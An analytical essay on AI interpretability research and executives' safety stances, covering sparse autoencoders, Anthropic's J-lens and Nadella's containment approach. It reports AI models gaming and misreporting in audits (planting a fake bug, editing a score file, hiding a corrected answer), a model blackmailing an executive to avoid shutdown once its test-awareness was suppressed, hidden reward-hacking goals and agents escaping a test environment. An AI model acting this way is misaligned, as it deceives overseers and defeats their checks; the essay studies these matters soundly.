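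Customers find it much harder to check whether a product protects against loss of control. A company might run an agent monitor for years without a serious incident and still not know whether the monitor had prevented one. It would learn more from a trial in which an independent tester gave agents opportunities to break the rules and counted how many attempts the monitor stopped.

Customers also decide which tests get funded. A bank has good reason to pay for tests for data leaks, and a chatbot company has good reason to pay for tests for forbidden content, but neither gains much from finding out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer is the more likely customer for that test, and a bad result could delay its product.

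## 2024–2026: Interpretability in American chief executives' speeches

Dario Amodei has made interpretability a large part of his public case that people can keep powerful AI safe. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, while safety tests and agent monitors check its behavior.

### How researchers find a feature

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A few positions in the list respond to one recognisable thing, but most respond to many unrelated words and ideas. This happens because of what researchers call superposition: the model has more concepts to store than positions, so it spreads each concept over many positions and uses each position for several concepts.

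A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that tries to untangle the jumble. AI Beat (2026) describes its output as a dictionary much larger than the original list, from which each set of activations uses only a few entries, called features. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. The autoencoder turns each set of activations into a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Most strengths are zero.
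3. It tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths. Training reduces the errors in the rebuilt version and penalises the autoencoder for using many features.
4. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name.
5. They raise or lower the feature's strength while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes as the name predicts.

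The autoencoder approximates the activations x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength. A common training method minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where λ sets the penalty's size.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, and the dictionary has directions for bridges (1, 0), fog (0, 1) and ships (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1.2, 1.6) could mean 1.2 units of bridges and 1.6 of fog, or 2 units of ships. Both rebuild the numbers exactly, but the first uses a total strength of 2.8 and the second only 2, so the penalty is lower for ships. Using the penalty to choose between them is a guess about how the model stores concepts. If the model was really combining bridges and fog, the autoencoder would give the wrong answer.

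### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic, one feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it.

The feature might have been active when the bridge came up without affecting what Claude wrote. Anthropic therefore turned up the feature's strength, and Claude started to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was much better evidence that the feature affected its writing.

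*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praised the experiment but questioned the feature's name, objecting that most of the text that activated it had nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers had named the feature after the text that activated it most strongly. A misleading name does little harm when the feature is for a landmark, but a feature called "deception" would be a poor way to detect deception if it usually responded to something else.

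### Amodei's essay and its 2027 target

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that many of the dangers of AI arise because people don't understand how models work. Programmers write an ordinary program's behaviour into it, but AI developers set the conditions for training, and the mechanisms that emerge are hard to predict or explain.

Amodei's main example was deception. If a model has learned to deceive people, its answers are unreliable evidence about whether it is deceptive. Amodei compared questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also thought interpretability could help developers block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and sell AI to businesses that have to explain their decisions by law, such as mortgage lenders.

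Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI" that developers would use to scan a model for problems such as lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. They would then train the model further to fix these problems and scan it again. He added in a footnote that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan results, because it might learn to produce a clean scan while keeping the problem.

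In the essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many the tools find, but they can't count natural faults that nobody has discovered. Anthropic had already run a test with a planted flaw, which one team introduced and several others tried to identify. Amodei reported that multiple teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. He also estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Anthropic had found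 about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be 3% of that number.

Amodei asked other companies to spend more on interpretability, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both already worked on it. Under Altman, OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan had included searching models' internal computations for problems. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs, had released Gemma Scope, a large public set of sparse autoencoders that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on every layer of two of its open models. Amodei also said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage with customers who needed explanations, and that rivals who disliked the idea should invest too.

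He didn't want governments to require scans, because the method was too new for anyone to write a sensible rule. He asked them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release. He expected this to encourage a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practice pushes competitors to match it.

He also asked for controls on chip exports to China. If democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, he argued, they might be able to use part of it to get interpretability ready. In a footnote he admitted he was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down even within democracies. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them requires little sacrifice from the company and is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Declaring the 2027 goal is riskier for Anthropic, because outsiders can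 hold it to the date even if they disagree about the wording.

### Google DeepMind puts less work into autoencoders

Amodei presented sparse autoencoders as one of the field's breakthroughs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritizing basic research on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they had put a lot of energy into the method without knowing how well it worked. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features it finds, so they decided to test it on a practical task.

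The task was to recognise harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, which gives each activation a weight and adds them up | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar examples |
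| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

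Smith and colleagues considered their result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify changing direction. Other groups' failures also influenced them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote that paper and were also on the DeepMind team, so the two studies were not fully independent. A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

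These results are a problem for Amodei's MRI comparison because a hospital scanner images something that doctors already know is there. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether models contain a set of true concepts for a scan to find.

DeepMind planned to continue its interpretability research by studying differences between models, models with deliberately planted deception, and models that reason at length before answering. It also kept autoencoders as a tool because they had quickly exposed misleading patterns in its own data. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can suggest a problem nobody had thought of, even if another method then has to confirm it.

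Amodei's essay partly answers the doubts. He wrote that progress was not all-or-nothing, since each advance would make some problems easier to diagnose. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't support the 2027 target, which requires tools that find most problems reliably.

### The "global workspace" paper

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published its most ambitious result so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that lists words a model is disposed to output at some point, though it may never output them.

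The researchers calculated how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. To read a new set of activations, they multiplied it by J and applied the model's usual final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Averaging helps separate the model's general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt.

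Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens finds the "J-space". About 25 word patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, a small part of the brain's information becomes available for speech and reasoning while most processing stays unconscious. The researchers think the J-space plays a similar role, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

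As with the bridge feature, the researchers tested the patterns by changing them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and Claude answered 8. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", it answered 6. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-space therefore seems to matter for some tasks and not for others.

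### Use in audits

The paper applies the lens to cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What Claude did | Words the lens showed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug and decided to plant a fake one | panic, fake |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | manipulation, realistic |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without disclosing it | hiding, secret |
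| Had another agent approve its action and treated this as a person's approval | fake, fraud, unsafe |

An auditor reading the full record could have noticed the edited score file without looking inside the model. The lens added evidence about intent, sometimes before Claude had written anything suspicious. That evidence could help an auditor tell a mistake from deception, but these cases don't show that the lens would find misconduct that left no other trace.

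A test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to the hidden problems Amodei worried about. In an invented scenario, Claude discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but it wrote in 71% of them that it was being tested. After the researchers removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Claude mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7%.

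Claude still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. But the result suggests that a model can score well on a safety test partly because it recognises the test. The finding was unflattering to a product Anthropic had already released, and the company had little commercial reason to publish it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted faults. Earlier researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the reward model, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the user asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the J-space of a comparison model without the hidden goal.

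Another experiment is in tension with Amodei's advice to keep scans separate from training. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its ethics. It then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing these new patterns reversed most of the improvement, so they had contributed to it. The researchers had not trained the model directly on the lens's readings. But if Anthropic used this technique widely, an auditor who saw "honest" in a reading would have to ask whether training had made the model honest or only made the word more common.

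### An outside check

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the findings at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't download Claude, so he and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

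They reproduced the tests on several languages and on spelling errors, and found a weak effect on what the model reported about its own thoughts. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen was less capable. Nanda was persuaded that models have some internal working memory and that the lens gives an imperfect view of it.

He was less sure about the blackmail experiment. Removing the patterns might only have stopped Claude from saying words like "test", and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may behave differently for that reason alone. He still expected some real effect. In the original runs, Claude never attempted blackmail, even in the ones where it didn't mention a test (about 52, going by the paper's percentages).

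Nanda thought the lens would be most useful for suggesting explanations that an auditor could check by other means. He expected many false alarms and did not expect it to flag everything important. "Basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar," he wrote. The paper contains a similar warning that a model might learn a bad habit so well that the habit no longer passes through the J-space. In mid-2026, then, with less than six months until 2027, the field had useful tools for investigating a suspicious model but was well short of reliably detecting most problems.

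### Why the subject suits a chief executive

Interpretability is much easier to present than most safety work. A model that keeps bringing up a bridge is funny, and people who have never heard of a reward model know what an MRI is. Interpretability also sounds like basic science, so a chief executive can talk about danger and discovery in the same speech. Anthropic describes words as being on Claude's "mind" and writes about reading its hidden thoughts, which is more vivid than a list of words with high scores.

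Some of the audience has noticed the repetition. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, opens its account of the July paper by noting that Anthropic has managed to monitor Claude's internal thoughts and asking "Again?" The publicity can still help Anthropic commercially. VentureBeat, in an article for business readers, described the company's efforts to understand how its models think as part of what set it apart from other labs.

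Most listeners can't check the claims, and even specialists can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its internals. The Qwen replication tested the method, but it could not confirm what Anthropic saw during its audit of Opus 4.6. A lab could therefore choose its most striking examples and leave out the failures.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's work is more than presentation. It published its code and arranged a public demonstration on open-weight models. It also gave Nanda an early draft and published his criticisms. He said the method was worth reproducing for audits of Gemini, Google's model, which is a small example of the race to the top that Amodei had hoped for. A company indifferent to safety might still do this for the scientific prestige. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its priorities if it delayed a launch because of an interpretability result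 when ordinary tests had found no problems.

### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

Chinese companies, as well as universities, do interpretability research. On 30 April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its models. Outsiders can browse their features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page.

Qwen said developers could use the tools to steer a model's answers by changing its features, sort and create training data, trace faults such as unwanted switching between languages, and choose tests that overlap less. Suppressing a feature for Chinese, for instance, can stop a model from slipping into Chinese when the user writes in English. These uses would improve a model or make it cheaper to develop. The announcement did not present the tools as a way to catch a deceptive model.

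Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) says interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". Amodei would probably agree, since he also wanted to use it commercially, but he presented it first as protection against models that people don't understand. Alibaba credited the work to the Qwen team as a whole, while Amodei set a target and a date under his own name.

Qwen-Scope's product focus makes it weak evidence that Alibaba's leaders worry about loss of control, because a company without that worry would have the same reasons to build it. But it is easier to check than much of Anthropic's work. Anyone with enough computing power can run a Qwen model, change one of the published features and see whether the model behaves as Alibaba says.

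## American executives who reject the case for alignment spending

Amodei treats alignment as an unsolved research problem that needs its own staff, budget and deadlines. Several of the most powerful people in American technology disagree, for different reasons. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, suspects the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks today's models won't lead to dangerous AI. Elon Musk, who was warning about AI years before Anthropic existed, says safety is every engineer's job. Mark Zuckerberg expects "normal guardrails" and demanding customers to keep AI safe.

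### Huang on the motives of AI labs

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called fears of existential threats from AI a "distraction" that was "not grounded on science", according to Ruberry (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang also thought AI leaders were irresponsible to frighten the public and must have some other motive.

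The investor Marc Andreessen had set out a fuller version of this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the debate to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely opposed alcohol and bootleggers supported because they profited when legal sellers closed. He counted some chief executives who asked for AI regulation among the bootleggers.

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $50 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless, because it would gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Legislators can reduce that advantage by exempting small developers. A company can also profit from a warning that is true.

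Huang supports some limits on what labs release. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* describes an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in which Huang said the United States already had plenty of laws and should apply them. If labs really had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". That is a harsher penalty than most advocates of alignment research propose. But he was talking about labs that admitted they couldn't contain their models, and a lab is much more likely to say it can fix the problem.

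In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), Dina contrasts Huang's advice that labs should slow down if they feel out of control with his later claim that there is no risk of AI ending the world by 2030. The two are compatible, since an experiment can be unsafe without threatening the world. Huang disagrees with Anthropic mainly about who should act. He wants each company to hold back its own unsafe products, without new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

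Huang has a financial interest too. According to critics cited by RBC-Ukraine, Nvidia gains more than anyone from the AI boom and would lose chip sales if regulation slowed it. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's warnings because of its motives has the same reason to distrust Nvidia's reassurance.

### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun objects on technical grounds, arguing that language models learn mostly from text, have a poor grasp of the physical world and can't plan well enough to become as intelligent as people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that controlling AI systems much smarter than people was urgent, LeCun replied that researchers first needed some hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". He compared the worry to asking in 1925 how to make transatlantic jet travel safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

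If he is right, OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying the wrong kind of system, and methods for interpreting or training language models might be of little use on whatever replaces them.

LeCun has also proposed a way to make the replacement safe. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the action with the lowest "cost". Designers would set part of the cost calculation so that the system could not change it by learning. A kitchen robot, for example, might assign a very high cost to moving a knife near a person, so it would find another way to do the task or stop.

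The cost functions are hard to write. If the robot measures danger by the people its camera can see, it might treat a room as safe because a dirty camera hides the people in it. Designers would have to anticipate many such mistakes, a problem close to the one alignment researchers already work on. LeCun left Meta to develop this kind of AI at his own company, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end.

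The events of 2026 weakened LeCun's argument for waiting. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. LeCun could be right that such systems will never match human intelligence, but they were already capable enough to need better control.

### Musk's case against a safety department

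Musk agrees that AI could be extremely dangerous. He told his followers in 2017 that AI was a much greater risk than North Korea, and he called for a pause in development before launching xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks would advise the new company. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had warned about developing AI too fast.

By 2026 former employees were accusing xAI of neglecting safety, and Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no large, independent safety departments but that their products were safe, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

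The idea behind this is reasonable, because the engineer who designs a valve usually knows best how it might fail, and a separate safety department can give everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about safety. A separate team can also be weak, as at OpenAI, where managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

But cars and rockets differ from language models in two relevant ways. A rocket that fails usually does so in plain view, whereas a model that deceives its testers may appear to have passed. Government agencies also investigate car defects and license rocket launches, so Tesla and SpaceX engineers don't make the final decisions about safety. An engineer with a launch deadline has little reason to spend three months looking for a fault that customers may never notice, unlike someone whose only job is to find such faults.

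xAI's record does not help Musk's case. In July 2025 it launched its Grok 4 model with no accompanying safety report, as the title of Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, puts it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called xAI's safety culture "reckless" and "completely irresponsible", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025). They worked for competitors, but anyone could see that the report was missing.

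Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving. Fortune (2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. By then, half of the founders had left. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

Former employees gave the technology site The Verge another explanation, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Another called safety "a dead org". The sources were anonymous and some may have left on bad terms, so their accounts alone would be fairly weak evidence.

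The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. In the institute's Summer 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", partly because xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. But they also criticized xAI's published safety framework, which didn't connect dangerous test results to release decisions. If safety had been everyone's job, it should have been visible in the company's tests and release rules even without a separate team.

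In September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, posting "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. He gave up nothing by posting this, and a general slowdown would have helped xAI, which was trying to catch up. He had also called for a pause in 2023, then started a new AI lab a few months later. Stronger evidence of a change of mind would be a safety team with named leaders, or an xAI launch that the company delayed because of a test.

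### Zuckerberg redefines alignment

Zuckerberg's position is the most detailed of the four. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he called the usual view of alignment "fundamentally flawed". He said people disagree about values, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone. He wanted many AI systems with different goals to keep one another in check, much as competing interests do in a democracy.

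One of his examples is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but he argued that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He expected cybersecurity to improve too if everyone had AI, because people would use it to find and repair weaknesses everywhere.

In the essay, alignment means "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Zuckerberg complained that a leading model had refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. He argued that nobody will trust an assistant with private information if it works against them, so companies have to solve alignment to sell assistants to billions of people.

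This argument supports spending on alignment, but as part of making a good product. In a 15 September post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that any lab that neglected alignment would "fall behind". He added that labs could face heavy liability for harm. In October he told the Financial Times, in an interview that the Irish Times republished, that he did not share an "anthropomorphic vision" of AI that would "go do its own thing".

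Customers can punish a company only for faults they notice. They will stop using an assistant that orders the wrong groceries, but probably not one that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring. Some users also have harmful goals. Zuckerberg accepts that assistants need legal and safety limits, so Meta would still have to make a model reliably refuse some requests, even when users word them cleverly.

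Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the worst risks, because a lab can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth 100 units has a model with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage to other people. The expected damage is 10 units, but the lab's own expected loss is at most 1. The lab would therefore expect to lose money by spending 5 units on safety work that removed the danger, even though the public would benefit. Liability cases can also take years to resolve. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states over child protection and social media addiction.

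The balance-of-power argument depends on defence keeping up with attack. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* draws a comparison with the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a ruling family splits and both sides have dragons. Spreading a weapon more evenly can start a war rather than prevent one. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg proposed changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That would be reasonable for fraud, but the first engineered pandemic could be a disaster.

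Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would lead to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development. The institute therefore campaigns on the subject as well as grading Meta, although an outside panel assigns the grades.

### What Meta has done

Meta's record is better than xAI's. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index, with a D+ overall.

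| Area | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |

The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to catastrophic risks. They criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise discouraging dissent. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect anything Zuckerberg wrote in August or September.

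In his September post, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its AI assistant, Muse, "for several months to focus on safety and security". He stressed that Meta had not asked competitors to do the same. Muse quickly became the most downloaded app in the United States after its launch on 8 September, so the delay may have been expensive. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Meta disclosed the delay only after the launch and did not show that Muse could have been ready earlier.

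A month later Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, before publishing its full safety report. *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Meta said the full report, with additional safety evaluations, would be available soon. Google had done much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta also kept Muse Wonder's weights closed and planned to sell its best versions directly to businesses. This was somewhat at odds with an essay that criticized other labs for building AI mainly for institutions, though Meta also offered cheaper access.

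Zuckerberg has promised that Meta will use the "significant majority" of its computing power to serve people, rather than to let AI improve itself. The promise requires little change because serving people is already Meta's business, and he gave no percentage. His essay also weakens the promise by suggesting that a self-improving system might become 100 times as efficient. If Meta had 100 units of computing power and gave such a system only 10, the system would have the equivalent of 1,000, compared with 90 for everyone else. Users would keep their advantage only if Meta passed the improvements on to their assistants.

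The essay also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them. That could be a real constraint, and few other chief executives have accepted one like it. But Zuckerberg controls the company and could replace directors who opposed him. If the board stopped a launch against his wishes, that would be good evidence that the arrangement worked.

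His refusal to join a slowdown also affects other companies. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a "weakest link" problem, in which one company that keeps going can make the others' restraint ineffective. So Meta could be careful with its own models and still make it harder for competitors to slow down.

### Nadella would rather not trust the model

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, agrees with Amodei that nobody understands AI models well enough. In an October 2026 post, he wrote that engineers could trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but could not do the same for AI. Amodei's response is to study the inside of the model, whereas Nadella proposes putting strong controls around it and "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", as quoted in Mint's *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent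 model trust*.

He called his post "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", according to Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*. Like Microsoft's security team, Nadella would treat a model as an insider, who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. An agent that pays invoices could work like this:

1. The model proposes a payment.
2. An ordinary program, which the model can't change, checks the supplier and the amount.
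3. A person approves anything above a set limit.
4. A separate log records each step, and staff can stop the agent halfway through.

Nadella rejects the idea that AI can simply monitor itself. A company might use one model to do a task, a second to check it and a third to watch both. According to Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks*, he objects that this creates "nested black boxes", in which people can't understand the checker any better than the model it checks. He thinks people must be able to read a model's written reasoning, but he doesn't assume that it shows how the model actually reached its answer.

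These controls would help even if every attempt at alignment failed, but a permitted action can still be harmful. The invoice agent could approve a series of small, false bills from a real supplier without ever reaching the limit. Microsoft's controls also don't protect anyone from a person who runs an open-weight model without them. Alignment reduces the chance that a model will try to do harm, and containment limits the damage if it does, so a company has good reason to pay for both.

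Microsoft would profit from Nadella's approach because it sells cloud services and security software. It has also funded a superintelligence team, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in November 2025. Suleyman said that the team would give up some capability to keep people in control, and that accelerating no matter the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Albergotti thought Suleyman's concern was genuine but noted that business customers also wanted more predictable AI.

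### Similarities with Chinese executives

Huang and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, both accuse American labs of exaggerating danger for their own benefit, and both defend open models. Nadella and Zhou both want controls outside the model, and both run companies that sell them. Zhou favours using AI to police AI, but Nadella warns against relying on that.

Zuckerberg's view of alignment also resembles the preference for corrigibility that Cognitive Revolution found among Chinese safety researchers, since both give less weight to instilling good values in the model itself. Anthropic's executives are unusual in the United States for describing alignment as a scientific problem that could determine whether people keep control of AI.

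The similarity does not extend to content restrictions. Zuckerberg wants assistants to serve the goals of individual users and objects to "a centralized dogma". Musk's former employees say he dislikes safety measures because he regards them as censorship. Chinese regulators test public chatbots for violations of core socialist values, and a company that refused to filter political content could not register one.

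## 2023 to August 2026: What Chinese lab leaders said about safety

Zhipu adopted OpenAI's language about safety early, which was unusual for a Chinese company. Under its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its co-founder Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor, the company talked about superalignment. That term clearly refers to human control of AI, unlike anquan, which can mean either safety or security. China's rules for public chatbots gave Zhipu no reason to raise the subject.

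In May 2024 Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. Cognitive Revolution reports that the Chinese signatories never published theirs. Its host calls this a real failure, though he adds that Anthropic later dropped its own firm commitments.

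Zhipu's leaders evidently knew about the problem of control and were willing to name it, but their use of the word "superalignment" doesn't show how many people they paid to work on it. A framework would have been better evidence, because outsiders could have compared it with what Zhipu then released.

### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, 姚 (2026) describes two interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, as the fullest public account of his thinking. In the passages 姚 quotes, Liang says that curiosity was his main reason for buying chips and that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also wants Chinese companies to contribute original technology, not just make money from other people's.

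In July 2026, a 42-page transcript of a closed meeting between Liang and investors on 20 May began to circulate. Speech recognition software produced the transcript, and an AI system tidied it without marking who was speaking. A note at the front says that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched for the audio but found no recording and no public confirmation from DeepSeek.

There is reasonable evidence that the transcript is genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the date and contents to the reporters of *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), although DeepSeek had not answered their questions. On 22 May, two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) also reported the main message, that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. The gist is therefore fairly reliable,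 but a single odd phrase could be a software transcription error.

The audience had come to discuss DeepSeek's first fundraising from outside investors, in which it was raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to Sinocism (2026), Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion.

李 and 温 report that Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. Models had learned to reason step by step in 2025 and were learning to act as agents in 2026. The next step was continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge as an employee does. He thought such a model could do almost anything people can, including developing its own successor. Robots would come last, and by then AI could do much of the work of building them.

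Nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI in almost four hours, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The omission matters most for the step where a model develops its own successor, which Liang presented to his investors as a milestone that would save labour. Many American researchers think people could lose the ability to correct what they have built at that point, and TC260's framework would warn of much the same thing in September. Liang came closest to discussing how a model might go wrong in a brief answer about hallucinations, which he treated as a product problem that better training could reduce and that was not a priority.

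Liang talked a great deal about restraint (克制), by which he meant restraint in making money, though an English reader could easily mistake it for caution about AI. DeepSeek sets its prices so that the computers running its models pay for themselves in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. (A machine that lasted five years would earn back its cost six times.) He said he could charge more and customers would use the models almost as much. DeepSeek had also chosen not to compete for consumers in 2025, because he expected much bigger opportunities later.

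His case for open weights also depended partly on limiting profits. He argued that if DeepSeek tried to make a hundredfold profit, another company could download the same model, settle for twentyfold and take its customers. At sixfold, he said, competitors couldn't match DeepSeek's costs, so it lost nothing by giving the weights away. Reuters, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, reported that DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open. His argument was about business rivals, and low prices would not discourage someone who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack.

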